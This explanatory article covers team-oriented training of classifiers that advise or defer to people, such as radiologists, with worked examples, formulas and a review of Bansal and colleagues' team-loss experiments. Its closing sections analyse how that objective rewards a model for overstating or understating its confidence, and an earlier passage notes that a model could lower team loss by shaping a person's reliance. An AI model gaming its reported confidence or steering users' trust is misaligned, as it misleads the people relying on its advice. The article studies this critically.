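# Training AI Models for Team Performance Instead of Standalone Accuracy

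## What does it mean to train a model for a team?

In team training, developers build a machine-learning model and score it by how well its whole team does, not just by how often the model is right on its own. The team is usually one model and one person, such as a radiologist and a program that looks for tumours in X-ray images. It can also be several models, where one that is cheaper to run answers the easy queries and passes the rest to a stronger one.

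Most developers make a model as accurate as they can and leave its users to work out how to use it well. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, describe this usual practice as optimising a model "in isolation". Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, question whether it produces the best model for a team.

### How ordinary training works

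A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. For example, a classifier that reads mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, estimates the probability that the woman has cancer as a number between 0 and 1. Every output above a threshold, say 0.5, is treated as "cancer". According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a person chooses that threshold; it isn't set by training.

To train the tool, developers collect images for which they know the right answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes training as a loop of two passes. In the forward pass, the model computes an output for each example, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the right answer. In the backward pass, an algorithm uses this error to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) so that the next forward pass gives a lower loss. After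 many rounds, the developers test the model on images that were not in the training set.

People usually judge a trained model by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. A model with 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80%. When nobody reviews or changes the model's answers, this is its standalone accuracy.

Accuracy makes a poor target for the training loop, though. A tiny change to one parameter rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one, so accuracy mostly stays flat and gives the algorithm no direction to move in. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that stands in for the one they actually care about. For classifiers the most popular choice is log-loss. Google's *Logistic regression*, a course page, gives the formula for two classes, here with $p_i$ for the model's output:

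$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

$N$ is the number of cases, and $y_i$ is 1 if case $i$ is cancer and 0 if it is not. For each case, one of the two terms in the bracket is zero. If the woman has cancer, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.6 gives 0.51, and 0.1 gives 2.30. Confident mistakes produce by far the largest losses, and the loss for a right answer keeps falling as the model's confidence increases.

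The formula includes only the patient's true condition and the model's output. A given output on a given patient gets the same penalty whether the radiologist would have spotted the tumour at a glance or missed it, and whether or not she would have looked at the tool's output. This is the right way to score a model if its output goes straight to the patient. Bansal and colleagues say the field implicitly assumes this, because developers who strive for accuracy alone treat the system as if it will function autonomously.

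If the model could be right everywhere, the assumption would be harmless. Models usually can't be, partly because their capacity, the range of patterns they can fit, is limited. A linear model with three inputs has four adjustable numbers, one weight for each input and one constant. Networks that classify images have millions. A model with too little capacity must make errors somewhere, even on the examples it trained on, and the loss function determines where. More capacity does not remove every error. Wilder and colleagues also list scarce data, unusual cases and context that only a human has. For example, a doctor who has treated a woman for years knows things about her that don't appear in any image.

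### Two arrangements

In the first arrangement, the AI advises and a person decides. A radiologist looks at the mammogram and the tool's output, then writes the report herself. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, call this by far the most popular way to set up a human-AI team. One example is Germany's breast screening programme, where two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, a conference with at least one head radiologist decides whether to recall her. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 12 sites in the programme, all of which used an AI system.

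In the second arrangement, the system decides which cases to keep and which to pass on. The same tool now processes every mammogram first. It issues the result when its estimate is clear enough and sends the remaining images to the radiologist, a step researchers call deferral. Nalisnick and colleagues note that online platforms already work this way. A model removes posts that plainly break the rules, and human moderators judge the ambiguous ones.

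The same AI system can assist people or make decisions on its own. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared several ways of using one system, including one in which it assisted the radiologists and one in which its answer was final on uncertain cases.

The two arrangements are easy to confuse because the radiologist handles some cases by herself in both, but they differ in who starts the hand-over. An advised radiologist sees the tool's answer and may set it aside. Under deferral, the system chooses which cases to hand over, and she never sees the ones it keeps, so she can't catch its mistakes there. A developer training an adviser also has to predict what the radiologist will do with the advice, whereas a developer training a deferring system can train the choice of when to hand over, because the software makes that choice.

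### What a team's result is worth

Counting right answers can mislead even for a model that works alone. In Google's example, a subtropical city has 25 days of snow in a century. A model that predicts "no snow" every day is 99.93% accurate but useless. For teams, counting right answers also ignores the value of people's time.

Team utility puts these things on one scale. In the version that Bansal and colleagues use, a right decision earns 1, a wrong decision costs a penalty $\beta$ of at least 1, and each case that the person works through costs an effort of $\lambda$. Over a batch of cases this gives

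$$\text{team utility} = \text{right} - \beta\cdot\text{wrong} - \lambda\cdot\text{cases the person works through}$$

The table compares four ways to handle an invented batch of 100 difficult mammograms, with a penalty of 5 and an effort cost of 0.2. The radiologist alone gets 85 right, and the tool alone gets 89.

| Who decides | Right | Wrong | Images the radiologist reads | Team utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
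| Radiologist alone | 85 | 15 | 100 | −10 |
| Tool alone | 89 | 11 | 0 | 34 |
| Tool advises, radiologist decides | 93 | 7 | 100 | 38 |
| System keeps 60 cases, passes on 40 | 92 | 8 | 40 | 44 |

The advised radiologist makes the most correct decisions, but deferral has the higher utility because it saves her 60 readings and adds only one mistake. If the utility deducted less than 0.1 per image for her effort, the advised radiologist would come out ahead. The "best" team therefore depends on how bad an error is and what an expert's time is worth, which somebody has to decide because training can't discover it. Bansal and colleagues warn that if a team underestimates these penalties, it may still make serious mistakes after optimisation. Wilder and colleagues also let the utility weight different errors differently, since a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm.

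Both mixed teams in the table get more cases right than either the radiologist or the tool alone. This is complementarity, which some researchers call synergy. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the common formal test, which requires the team's loss to be strictly lower than either the human's or the AI's alone. A team with 87 right decisions here would fail that test because it would do better than the radiologist but worse than the tool.

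An advised team's performance depends on reliance, which is how often the person adopts the AI's answer as her own. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure reliance only over the cases where the two disagree, because agreement doesn't show whom the person followed. In the invented batch, the radiologist and the tool agree on 80 images and are right on 77 of them. On the other 20, the tool is right on 12 and the radiologist on the remaining 8. She takes the tool's answer on 12 of the 20, a reliance of 60%, and is right on 10 of those. She keeps her own answer on the other 8 and is right on 6. The team is therefore right on 77 + 10 + 6 = 93 images.

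The same 60% reliance rate could have produced a worse result. Had she followed the tool on 7 images where it was right and 5 where it was wrong, she would have finished with 77 + 7 + 3 = 87 correct. The result depends heavily on which cases she follows the tool on, and the reliance rate alone doesn't show this. Guo and colleagues therefore split a team's losses into those that come from following the AI too often or too rarely and those that come from following it on the wrong cases. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) make a related point in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, where they tie complementarity to each side's ability to correct the other's errors. In the good version of the batch, the radiologist follows the tool's advice to a correct answer in 10 cases she would have got wrong and to a wrong answer in 2 she would have got right, which puts the team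 8 ahead of her alone. She also corrects 6 of the tool's errors and wrongly overrules it twice, which puts the team 4 ahead of the tool.

Researchers disagree about when people rely too much on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the common definition, in which over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Guo and colleagues object that this definition leads to contradictions. When a team does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, people seem to follow the AI too little, yet experimenters often attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as over-reliance. They prefer to compare a person's reliance with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. The objection seems right, because a radiologist who follows a tool that is nearly always correct on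 a certain kind of image has not made an error of judgement each time the tool is wrong.

She needs some sign of when to follow the tool, and the obvious one is its stated confidence. This is useful only if the tool is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated tool gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. If one woman in a hundred has cancer, a tool that outputs 1% for every woman is calibrated on average but useless. Nalisnick and colleagues treat this as the weakest form of calibration. Stronger forms require confidence to match outcomes within smaller and smaller groups of patients.

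Deferral also requires good probabilities. If only accuracy matters, the system should pass a case to a person whenever that person is more likely to be right than the model's top answer. For example, when the tool gives its answer a 70% probability and a radiologist gets 85% of such images right, the image should go to her. If her time also counts, the system should keep somewhat more cases.

### The team objective

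Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, set the ordinary training objective beside one for teams. Written as averages over all cases, the two are

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m(x),\,y)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{team:}\quad \min_{m}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x,\,m(x),\,h(x)),\,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the case, $y$ the truth, $m(x)$ the model's advice and $h(x)$ the person's own judgement. The function $f$ describes how the team reaches a final decision from these, and $\ell$ is the loss on that decision. When effort matters, developers add a penalty for it to the loss. An objective that falls as team utility rises is called a team loss.

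Ordinary training is the special case in which $f$ returns $m(x)$, so the model's answer is final. At the other extreme, $f$ always returns $h(x)$, so the radiologist ignores the tool and nothing the developers do to the model changes the result. The interesting cases lie between these extremes. Amin and colleagues have advisers in mind, but the same form covers deferral, where $f$ returns the model's answer on the cases the system keeps and the person's answer on the ones it passes on. It also covers systems that combine the two judgements by a vote or a formula.

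The methods of team training differ mainly in what they assume about $f$. For an adviser, $f$ might describe a person who accepts any answer above a certain stated confidence, one who takes advice only when she is unsure, or one who grows less willing to listen each time the tool contradicts something she feels certain about. The methods also need different data. Wilder and colleagues train on cases with a recorded human answer. Bansal and colleagues represent the person by a single number, the probability that she is right when she does the task herself.

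Developers build much of $f$ themselves in a deferring system, but for an adviser $f$ is an empirical claim about how people behave, and it can be false. In Campagner and colleagues' framework, the way two judgements combine depends on the situation, including the state of mind of the person combining them. It may be partly random, and it may be impossible to describe completely. Any $f$ that a developer can write down is then a simplification, and a model that fits it closely may not suit the actual radiologist.

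Training a model for a team raises the theoretical question of how a model that is right less often could leave its team right more often. It also raises practical questions. Can developers train a model together with the choice of when to ask a person? Does a formula for when people accept advice match their behavior closely enough, and how much of the gain remains when real people replace the formula? Does training for the team still help once the model is far better than the person it advises? Language models that hand hard queries to a stronger model or a person raise similar questions. When a model advises a person, its output can also affect how much she relies on it. The model might therefore lower the team's loss by changing her reliance as well as by being right, and it is not clear how often a team objective would reward that.

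## How can a less accurate model make a better team?

A model's advice affects the team's result only when the person adopts it. If a radiologist ignores a model's output on some kinds of cases, its accuracy on those cases doesn't help the team, although it counts towards the model's standalone accuracy. A model that is worse on those cases but better on the ones where she takes advice can be less accurate on its own and still more useful to her.

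### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a person has 100 cases to decide. She is confident about 60 of them, gets 90% of those right and ignores any advice about them. She is unsure about the other 40 and would get only half of them right alone, so she accepts the model's answers. The developers can give her one of two models. Model A is right on 90% of the confident cases and 60% of the unsure ones. Model B is right on 60% of the confident cases and 80% of the unsure ones.

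| Who decides | Right on the 60 confident cases | Right on the 40 unsure cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Model A alone | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Model B alone | 36 | 32 | 68 |
| Person advised by A | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Person advised by B | 54 | 32 | 86 |

Model A is ten points more accurate than model B, yet the team gets eight more cases right with B. B makes 18 more errors than A on the confident cases, but these don't lower the team's accuracy because the person never adopts them. The team with A only matches A alone, while the team with B is more accurate than either the person or B alone, which is called complementarity.

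The result depends on her ignoring advice when she is confident. If she accepts it on some of those 60 cases, the team's expected score with A stays the same, because A is as accurate on them as she is. With B, her chance of being right drops from 90% to 60% on each case where she accepts advice, so B's lead shrinks by 0.3 per case and is gone at about 27 cases. If she accepts advice on everything, the team scores the same as the model alone, which is 78 with A and 68 with B.

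She may also turn down advice when she is unsure. B beats A by 0.2 on each unsure case where she follows it, so if she follows the model on $u$ unsure cases and $k$ confident ones,

$$\text{B's lead} = 0.2u - 0.3k$$

B is the better teammate only if $u$ is more than one and a half times $k$. At 30 unsure cases and 20 confident ones, the two models tie. This assumes that she can't tell B's wrong answers from its right ones. If she can spot some of them, B is still better at somewhat lower ratios of $u$ to $k$.

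Unlike the expert in the example, real experts don't always ignore advice when they are confident. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions improved their assessments when they had been uncertain, as in the example, but worsened them when they had been confident that a disease was absent. A model like B would be risky for these radiologists because its errors fall on the cases where the example relies on the expert ignoring its advice.

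### Why accuracy and team value come apart

If one model could be right on 90% of the confident cases and 80% of the unsure ones, it would score 86 both alone and in the team, and developers would not have to choose between A and B. They have to choose only because the model's capacity is limited. Bansal and colleagues say their argument applies when the model has a "fixed inductive bias", meaning roughly that the kinds of pattern it can represent are set in advance. They illustrate this with a classifier that can only draw a straight line between two classes of points. The user accepts confident answers and checks the points close to the line. The line that log-loss selects gets the most points right, but it passes so close to one correctly classified cluster that the user has to check it. A different line stays well clear of this cluster but misclassifies another. It is less accurate, but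 it gives the user more right answers that she can accept without checking. Wilder and colleagues tested the role of capacity experimentally.

Another reason is that people respond imperfectly to advice, and an accurate answer does little for the team if the person overrides it. Alex Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, attribute this under-response more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to a low opinion of the AI.

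Imperfect response favours a model like B only if it is selective, though. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), which studies advice on sequences of decisions, includes the case of a person who follows either all of the advice or none of it. If she follows it with probability $\theta$, then

$$\text{expected result} = \theta\cdot(\text{result of the advice}) + (1-\theta)\cdot(\text{result of her usual practice})$$

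Developers can change only the outcome of following the advice, so their best option is a model that recommends the best decisions, whatever $\theta$ is. In the 100-case example, a person who follows the advice half of the time, regardless of the case, averages 76 correct decisions with A and 71 with B. B does better in the original example because the person follows its advice in exactly the cases that B handles well.

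Human effort also has a cost, and it can favour either model. In Bansal and colleagues' illustration it favours the less accurate line, which saves the user some checking. In the 100-case example it may favour A. The person there works through 60 cases whichever model advises her, and where the law allows a model to decide alone, A could handle all 100 cases with no human effort. In terms of the penalty $\beta$ and the effort cost $\lambda$, the team utilities are

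$$\text{A alone: } 78-22\beta \qquad\qquad \text{person advised by B: } 86-14\beta-60\lambda$$

If the penalty for a mistake, $\beta$, is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, A alone scores 56 and the person advised by B scores 42. If $\beta$ is 5 instead, the person advised by B does better, scoring −14 while A alone scores −32.

How much effort people put in also depends on the AI. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports an argument by Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations. The better an AI gets, the less likely a careful review is to catch an error, so workers review less carefully and it costs their employer more to keep them careful. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by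 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. By that account, the better model led to worse decisions because the recruiters took less care. It isn't clear that moving the model's errors to other cases, as B does, would fix that.

The remaining reason is that a model can be accurate about things the person already knows. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, distinguish the value of an AI's information on its own from the value it adds to what the person already has. The added value can be much larger. In their example, one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. A positive result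 from either one alone puts the chance of disease at only 6.5%, probably too low to justify treatment. If they rely on separate evidence and both give a positive result, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI mainly summarises an X-ray that an expert has already read, it may add almost nothing for her, however accurate it is.

Shared evidence can even do harm, because people tend to count it twice. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray makes disease four times as likely as not, and something in the patient's history points the other way by six to one. Together they put the chance of disease at 40%. An AI that has seen only the X-ray outputs 80%. If the doctor treats this as fresh evidence, she counts the shadow twice, arrives at 73% and makes the wrong decision. Agarwal and colleagues found signs of this in their experiment. Their AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the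 pooled opinion of five specialists, yet access to it did not improve the radiologists' average performance. Access helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. The model that best fitted the radiologists' behaviour combined two errors: they gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves. Wharton Human AI Research concludes that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the person doesn't already have, can sometimes produce a better team. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because it used only one AI model.

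### When the gap closes

The most accurate model also makes the best team if it can learn the true probabilities and the person uses them rationally. The argument is simplest for a person who either accepts the model's answer or decides the case herself, and who is equally likely to be right on every case she decides.

Consider first what ordinary training does to a model with enough capacity and data. Suppose 70% of the women whose mammograms look a certain way have cancer. If the model outputs $p$ for these images, its average log-loss on them is

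$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The same holds for every other kind of image, so the model that minimises log-loss outputs the true probability everywhere. No other model with the same inputs can be more accurate.

On each image, the radiologist can accept the model's answer or read the image herself. Accepting is worth more the likelier the answer is to be right, while reading the image has a fixed value that depends on her skill and the cost of her time. The team can't do better than the better of these two options. If she sees the true probability that the answer is right, she picks the better option every time, so team training can't improve the team's performance.

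Models A and B both fall short of this standard. If they use the same inputs, and those inputs show which cases the person finds easy, a model that had learned the true probabilities would be at least as accurate as A on the confident cases and as B on the unsure ones, so it would score at least 86 alone.

Calibration alone does not close the gap. Suppose a person is right on 75% of cases of every kind. One model is 80% accurate and attaches 80% confidence to every answer. She always follows it, and the team gets 80 out of 100 right. Another model is 90% confident on 60 cases and 50% confident on the other 40, and it is right at those rates. It is only 74% accurate, but she can follow it on the 60 and decide the 40 herself, so the team gets 54 + 30 = 84 right. Both models are calibrated, but only the less accurate one's confidence helps her decide when to overrule it. Li and Steyvers (2025),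 in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term metacognitive sensitivity for how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They derive conditions under which higher sensitivity outweighs a loss of accuracy, and in their behavioural experiment people made better decisions when the AI's sensitivity was higher. A model that outputs the true probabilities given its inputs has as much metacognitive sensitivity as those inputs allow.

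The argument gets weaker when the person blends the model's output with information of her own. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues prove that a more precise AI always adds more for a rational person, but only at a given overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. If $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ are the precision of her judgement and the AI's, and $\rho$ is the overlap, the AI adds a precision of

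$$\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{1/\tau_A - \rho^2/\tau_H}$$

Say she averages 100 equally good pieces of evidence and the AI also averages 100, including 80 of hers. By the formula, the AI's output is worth 11 new pieces of evidence to her. An AI that averaged only the 20 pieces she lacks would be far less accurate alone, but its output would be worth 20. Even a perfectly rational person can't completely separate the new evidence from the old once the AI has mixed them into one number. So rational use closes the gap for someone who accepts or rejects answers whole, but not always for someone who weighs them against her own evidence.

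A person who counts shared evidence twice can do worse still. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for such a person's accuracy. Suppose she is right 76% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully and already has 90% of its evidence. According to the formula, her accuracy falls from 76% to 75% as the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to about 65%. It returns to 76% only when the AI's accuracy reaches about 74%. Seeing the AI's answer would never lower a rational person's accuracy.

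A loss of one point is small and requires a large overlap. Kong and colleagues also fitted their model to data from people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from one of two language models released in 2024. They estimated overlaps of only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, whereas losses for a fully trusting person start only above 50%. They also ruled out that people ignored the overlap completely. Help from the AI raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, although people gave its information only about a quarter of the weight that a rational person would.

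## How is team utility turned into a loss function, and what did the first tests find?

A team loss needs an exact rule for what the person does with the model's advice. *Optimizing AI for Teamwork* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses one of the simplest rules, in which the person either accepts the model's answer unchanged or ignores it and does the task herself. The paper is the first draft of work that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021 at AAAI, a large AI conference. Both versions use the same derivation, but their tests and results differ.

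### From payoffs to a threshold

The paper calls the person's two options Accept and Solve. Accepting costs her nothing, while solving costs the effort $\lambda$ whether or not she gets the case right. Together with the reward of 1 and the penalty $\beta$, this gives four possible payoffs:

| | Decision right | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $1$ | $-\beta$ |
| Solve | $1-\lambda$ | $-\beta-\lambda$ |

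To predict which option she takes, Bansal and colleagues assume that she is equally accurate on every case she solves, with a probability $a$ of being right. They also assume that she believes the model's stated confidence and rationally picks the option with the higher expected payoff. If the model states a confidence of $q$, the two options are worth

$$\text{Accept: } q-(1-q)\beta \qquad\qquad \text{Solve: } a-(1-a)\beta-\lambda$$

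She accepts when the first is at least as large as the second, which works out as

$$q \;\ge\; c = a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

In the main example, the person is always right ($a=1$), a mistake subtracts 1 from the team's utility, and the effort of solving a case subtracts 0.5. The threshold $c$ is then 0.75, and a person who solves every case herself gets a utility of 0.5 per case. Since she has no mistakes for the model to correct, it can only help by saving her effort, and every wrong answer she accepts from it reduces that benefit.

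If the penalty for a mistake is 9 instead of 1, the threshold rises, and she accepts only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.95. If she is right on just 80% of cases and the penalty is 1, the threshold falls to 0.55, and she accepts nearly every answer from a two-class model.

The assumptions are strong. A radiologist who finds some images easy and others hard has no single accuracy $a$, so her best threshold would differ from image to image. People also judge advice by more than its stated confidence. Bansal and colleagues mention Tesla drivers, who often override Autopilot because of the road or weather. They chose the simple case on purpose, arguing that if developers can't optimise for this user, more realistic users may be even harder to optimise for. They also warn that trusting every confident answer can be dangerous in real use, since models can fail in unexpected ways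 when conditions change.

### The utility of a single case

During training, developers know the true class of each case. Let $h_y$ be the probability that the model gives to that class. Bansal and colleagues define the expected team utility of the case as

$$\psi = \begin{cases}(1+\beta)\,h_y-\beta & \text{if the model's confidence is at least } c\\[2pt] (1+\beta)\,a-\beta-\lambda & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

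The upper line applies when the person accepts, and the lower line is the fixed value of her own work. With the numbers of the main example, the upper line becomes $2h_y-1$ and the lower one 0.5:

| Model's probability for the true class | What the person does | Expected team utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Accepts a wrong answer | −0.9 |
| 0.25 | Accepts a wrong answer | −0.5 |
| 0.40 | Solves the case | 0.5 |
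| 0.60 | Solves the case | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | Accepts a right answer | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | Accepts a right answer | 0.9 |

Log-loss penalises the model more for giving the correct answer a probability of 0.40 than 0.60, because only the first is a mistake. Team utility is the same in both cases, since the person discards the model's answer either way. A model with little capacity can therefore give up accuracy on such cases without lowering team utility.

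The negative of $\psi$ is a team loss. In the draft, Bansal and colleagues also shifted the utility so that it was never negative and then took its logarithm, to make the team loss easier to compare with log-loss and to penalise confident mistakes heavily. The published version uses expected utility itself, which increases linearly with $h_y$ wherever the person accepts.

### The flat region

In the example, the loss is flat when the model's output is between 0.25 and 0.75, so the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the model, is zero there. A model with random starting values is unsure about nearly everything, so all its outputs fell in this flat region. The draft reports that the loss stayed constant however long training went on.

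Bansal and colleagues got around this by training a model on log-loss first, then on the team loss. Such a model already gives some confident answers, so the team loss has a slope on those cases that training can follow. But the result then depends on the starting model. The most accurate model may be a local minimum of the team loss, where every small change raises the loss even though a much better model exists further away. In the draft's tests, wherever the team loss failed to raise utility, the final model made the same predictions as the log-loss model it started from. Switching to Adam, another widely used training algorithm, didn't help.

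Another way to remove the flat region is to assume a less rational person. An appendix to the draft describes a user who, with a small probability $\epsilon$, ignores the threshold and chooses between Accept and Solve at random. She then accepts an unsure answer with probability $\epsilon/2$, so the model's output has at least a small effect on utility everywhere. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the penalty for a mistake is 1, the utility rises by 0.1 per unit of $h_y$ in the formerly flat region and by 1.9 where she normally accepts.

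Bansal and colleagues also considered giving more weight to the cases that matter, as developers do when some errors do more harm than others. The weights would depend on the model's outputs, because those determine when the person accepts its recommendation. Each round of training would therefore change the weights for the next, and their initial analysis suggested that the process tends to oscillate without settling.

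### The tests

Bansal and colleagues trained a linear model and a small neural network with two hidden layers on each of six datasets. Scenario1 and Moons are synthetic, with two features each, and Scenario1 follows the straight-line illustration from the previous section. German and Fico concern credit, Recidivism concerns reoffending, and MIMIC holds hospital records. The people in these tests are simulated and follow the threshold rule exactly.

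The draft gives these changes from log-loss to team loss, averaged over 150 runs:

| Dataset | Features | Cases | Linear model: accuracy | Linear model: utility | Network: accuracy | Network: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 2 | 10,000 | −0.16 | +0.165 | −0.04 | +0.008 |
| Moons | 2 | 10,000 | −0.01 | +0.020 | 0.00 | +0.007 |
| German | 24 | 1,000 | −0.004 | +0.009 | −0.02 | +0.003 |
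| Fico | 39 | 9,861 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.01 | +0.018 |
| Recidivism | 13 | 6,172 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 | +0.001 |
| MIMIC | 714 | 21,139 | 0.000 | +0.001 | 0.00 | +0.003 |

Training for team utility on Scenario1 lowered the linear model's accuracy from 86% to 70% but raised the team's utility from 0.59 to about 0.755. On real data the largest gain in utility was 0.018, about what the person would save by solving four fewer cases in every hundred. Bansal and colleagues say that either these datasets leave no room for improvement or the training procedure fails to find it. They can't tell which, because nobody knows the best utility a given kind of model could reach.

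Where utility rose, the results followed two patterns. On Scenario1 and German, the model became less accurate on cases the person solves and gave more confident answers on the rest. On Moons, MIMIC with the linear model, and Fico with the network, it became more accurate on cases where the person accepts its answer but made fewer predictions with very high confidence.

They also added copies of the rarer class to German and MIMIC to test whether its rarity was limiting the gains. The results were mixed, although the draft concludes that this helped on both datasets. On German, the network's gain rose from 0.003 to 0.024, but the linear model's fell from 0.009 to 0.004. On MIMIC, the linear model's gain rose from 0.001 to 0.002, but the network's fell from 0.003 to 0.002.

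The published version repeats the comparison over 50 random splits of the data and reports two measures. Expected utility is the average of $\psi$, so it depends on the model's predicted probability. Realised payoff applies the payoff table to the decisions themselves, so an accepted right answer earns 1 whether the model was 76% or 99% confident. Team training raised expected utility in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, but it raised realised payoff in only three, all on synthetic data. With the linear model on MIMIC, expected utility rose by 0.066 while realised payoff fell by 0.035.

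On Fico and Recidivism, expected utility after team training was almost exactly 0.500, which is what the person earns alone. According to an appendix, the linear model learned "to be always uncertain", so the person solved every case herself. Bansal and colleagues count this as an improvement because the log-loss models had an expected utility below 0.5. But those models' realised payoffs, which count actual decisions, were 0.575 on Fico and 0.52 on Recidivism. By that measure, the person did better with the log-loss model than alone, and team training removed the benefit. On Fico the loss was 0.075 per case, equal to the effort of solving 15 more cases in every hundred.

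The draft reports a single "utility", which is 0.58 and 0.53 for the linear log-loss models on these two datasets. These values are close to the published realised payoffs and well above the published expected utilities, so the draft's gains are probably in realised payoff. If so, realised payoff held steady or rose slightly in the draft but often fell in the published tests.

The claims became more cautious between the draft and the published version. The draft's answer to whether the most accurate AI is the best possible teammate is "No". In the published abstract, Bansal and colleagues answer "not necessarily", and the benefit they report is in expected team utility.

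### Why expected utility can rise while realised payoff falls

Bansal and colleagues attribute the gap to a "loss-metric mismatch". *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) coined this term for the problem that a training loss is often a poor stand-in for the measure developers care about. The paper shows that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the loss during training and the error rate on new images follow differently shaped curves. The term fits the published results but doesn't explain why the two measures should move in opposite directions. The formula for $\psi$ suggests a more specific cause, which Bansal and colleagues do not give.

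When the person accepts, their derivation sets her chance of being right equal to $h_y$. That would be correct if she picked her answer at random using the model's probabilities, choosing "cancer" eight times in ten when the model gives it 80%. But she always adopts the model's top answer. Suppose that answer is right with a true probability of $p$, and the model states a confidence of $q$ that is high enough for her to accept. With $\beta = 1$, the averages are

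$$\text{expected utility} = (2p-1)(2q-1) \qquad\qquad \text{realised payoff} = 2p-1$$

The first depends on the stated confidence and the second does not. For any $p$ above one half, expected utility keeps rising as the model overstates its confidence. Take cases where the top answer is right 80% of the time:

| Stated confidence | What the person does | Expected utility | Realised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
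| 0.70 | Solves the case | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | Accepts | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | Accepts | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | Accepts | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The honest answer of 0.80 gets the lowest score of the four, even though none of the others leads to a better decision. A model can score higher by claiming certainty or by understating its confidence so that the person ignores its answer.

Log-loss doesn't have this flaw, because the true probability always gives the lowest average loss. Statisticians call such a score proper. Realised payoff is also proper for this user. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that this holds for anyone who trusts a forecast and takes the best action for it. On average, a false forecast can't earn her more than the true probability, but it can earn her just as much, which is why 0.80 and 1.00 have the same realised payoff in the table.

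A model with unlimited capacity could maximise expected utility without harming the team. It would report full confidence wherever the top answer is right more than 75% of the time and confidence below the threshold everywhere else, so the person would accept exactly the answers she should. The harm arises when the model is too limited to treat each case separately.

Suppose a linear model gives three equally common kinds of case confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and these match its accuracy. Doubling all of its weights and its constant raises the confidences to about 0.84, 0.94 and 0.99. Average expected utility rises from 0.50 to 0.53, but average realised payoff falls from 0.63 to 0.60 because the person now accepts the first kind of case, which she should have solved herself. The linear model on MIMIC shows this pattern, with realised payoff exceeding expected utility by 0.106 before team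 training and by only 0.005 afterwards. Overstated confidence would narrow the gap, since the two measures are equal at a stated confidence of 1. Sending more cases to the person would also narrow it, and we can't separate the two effects from the averages alone.

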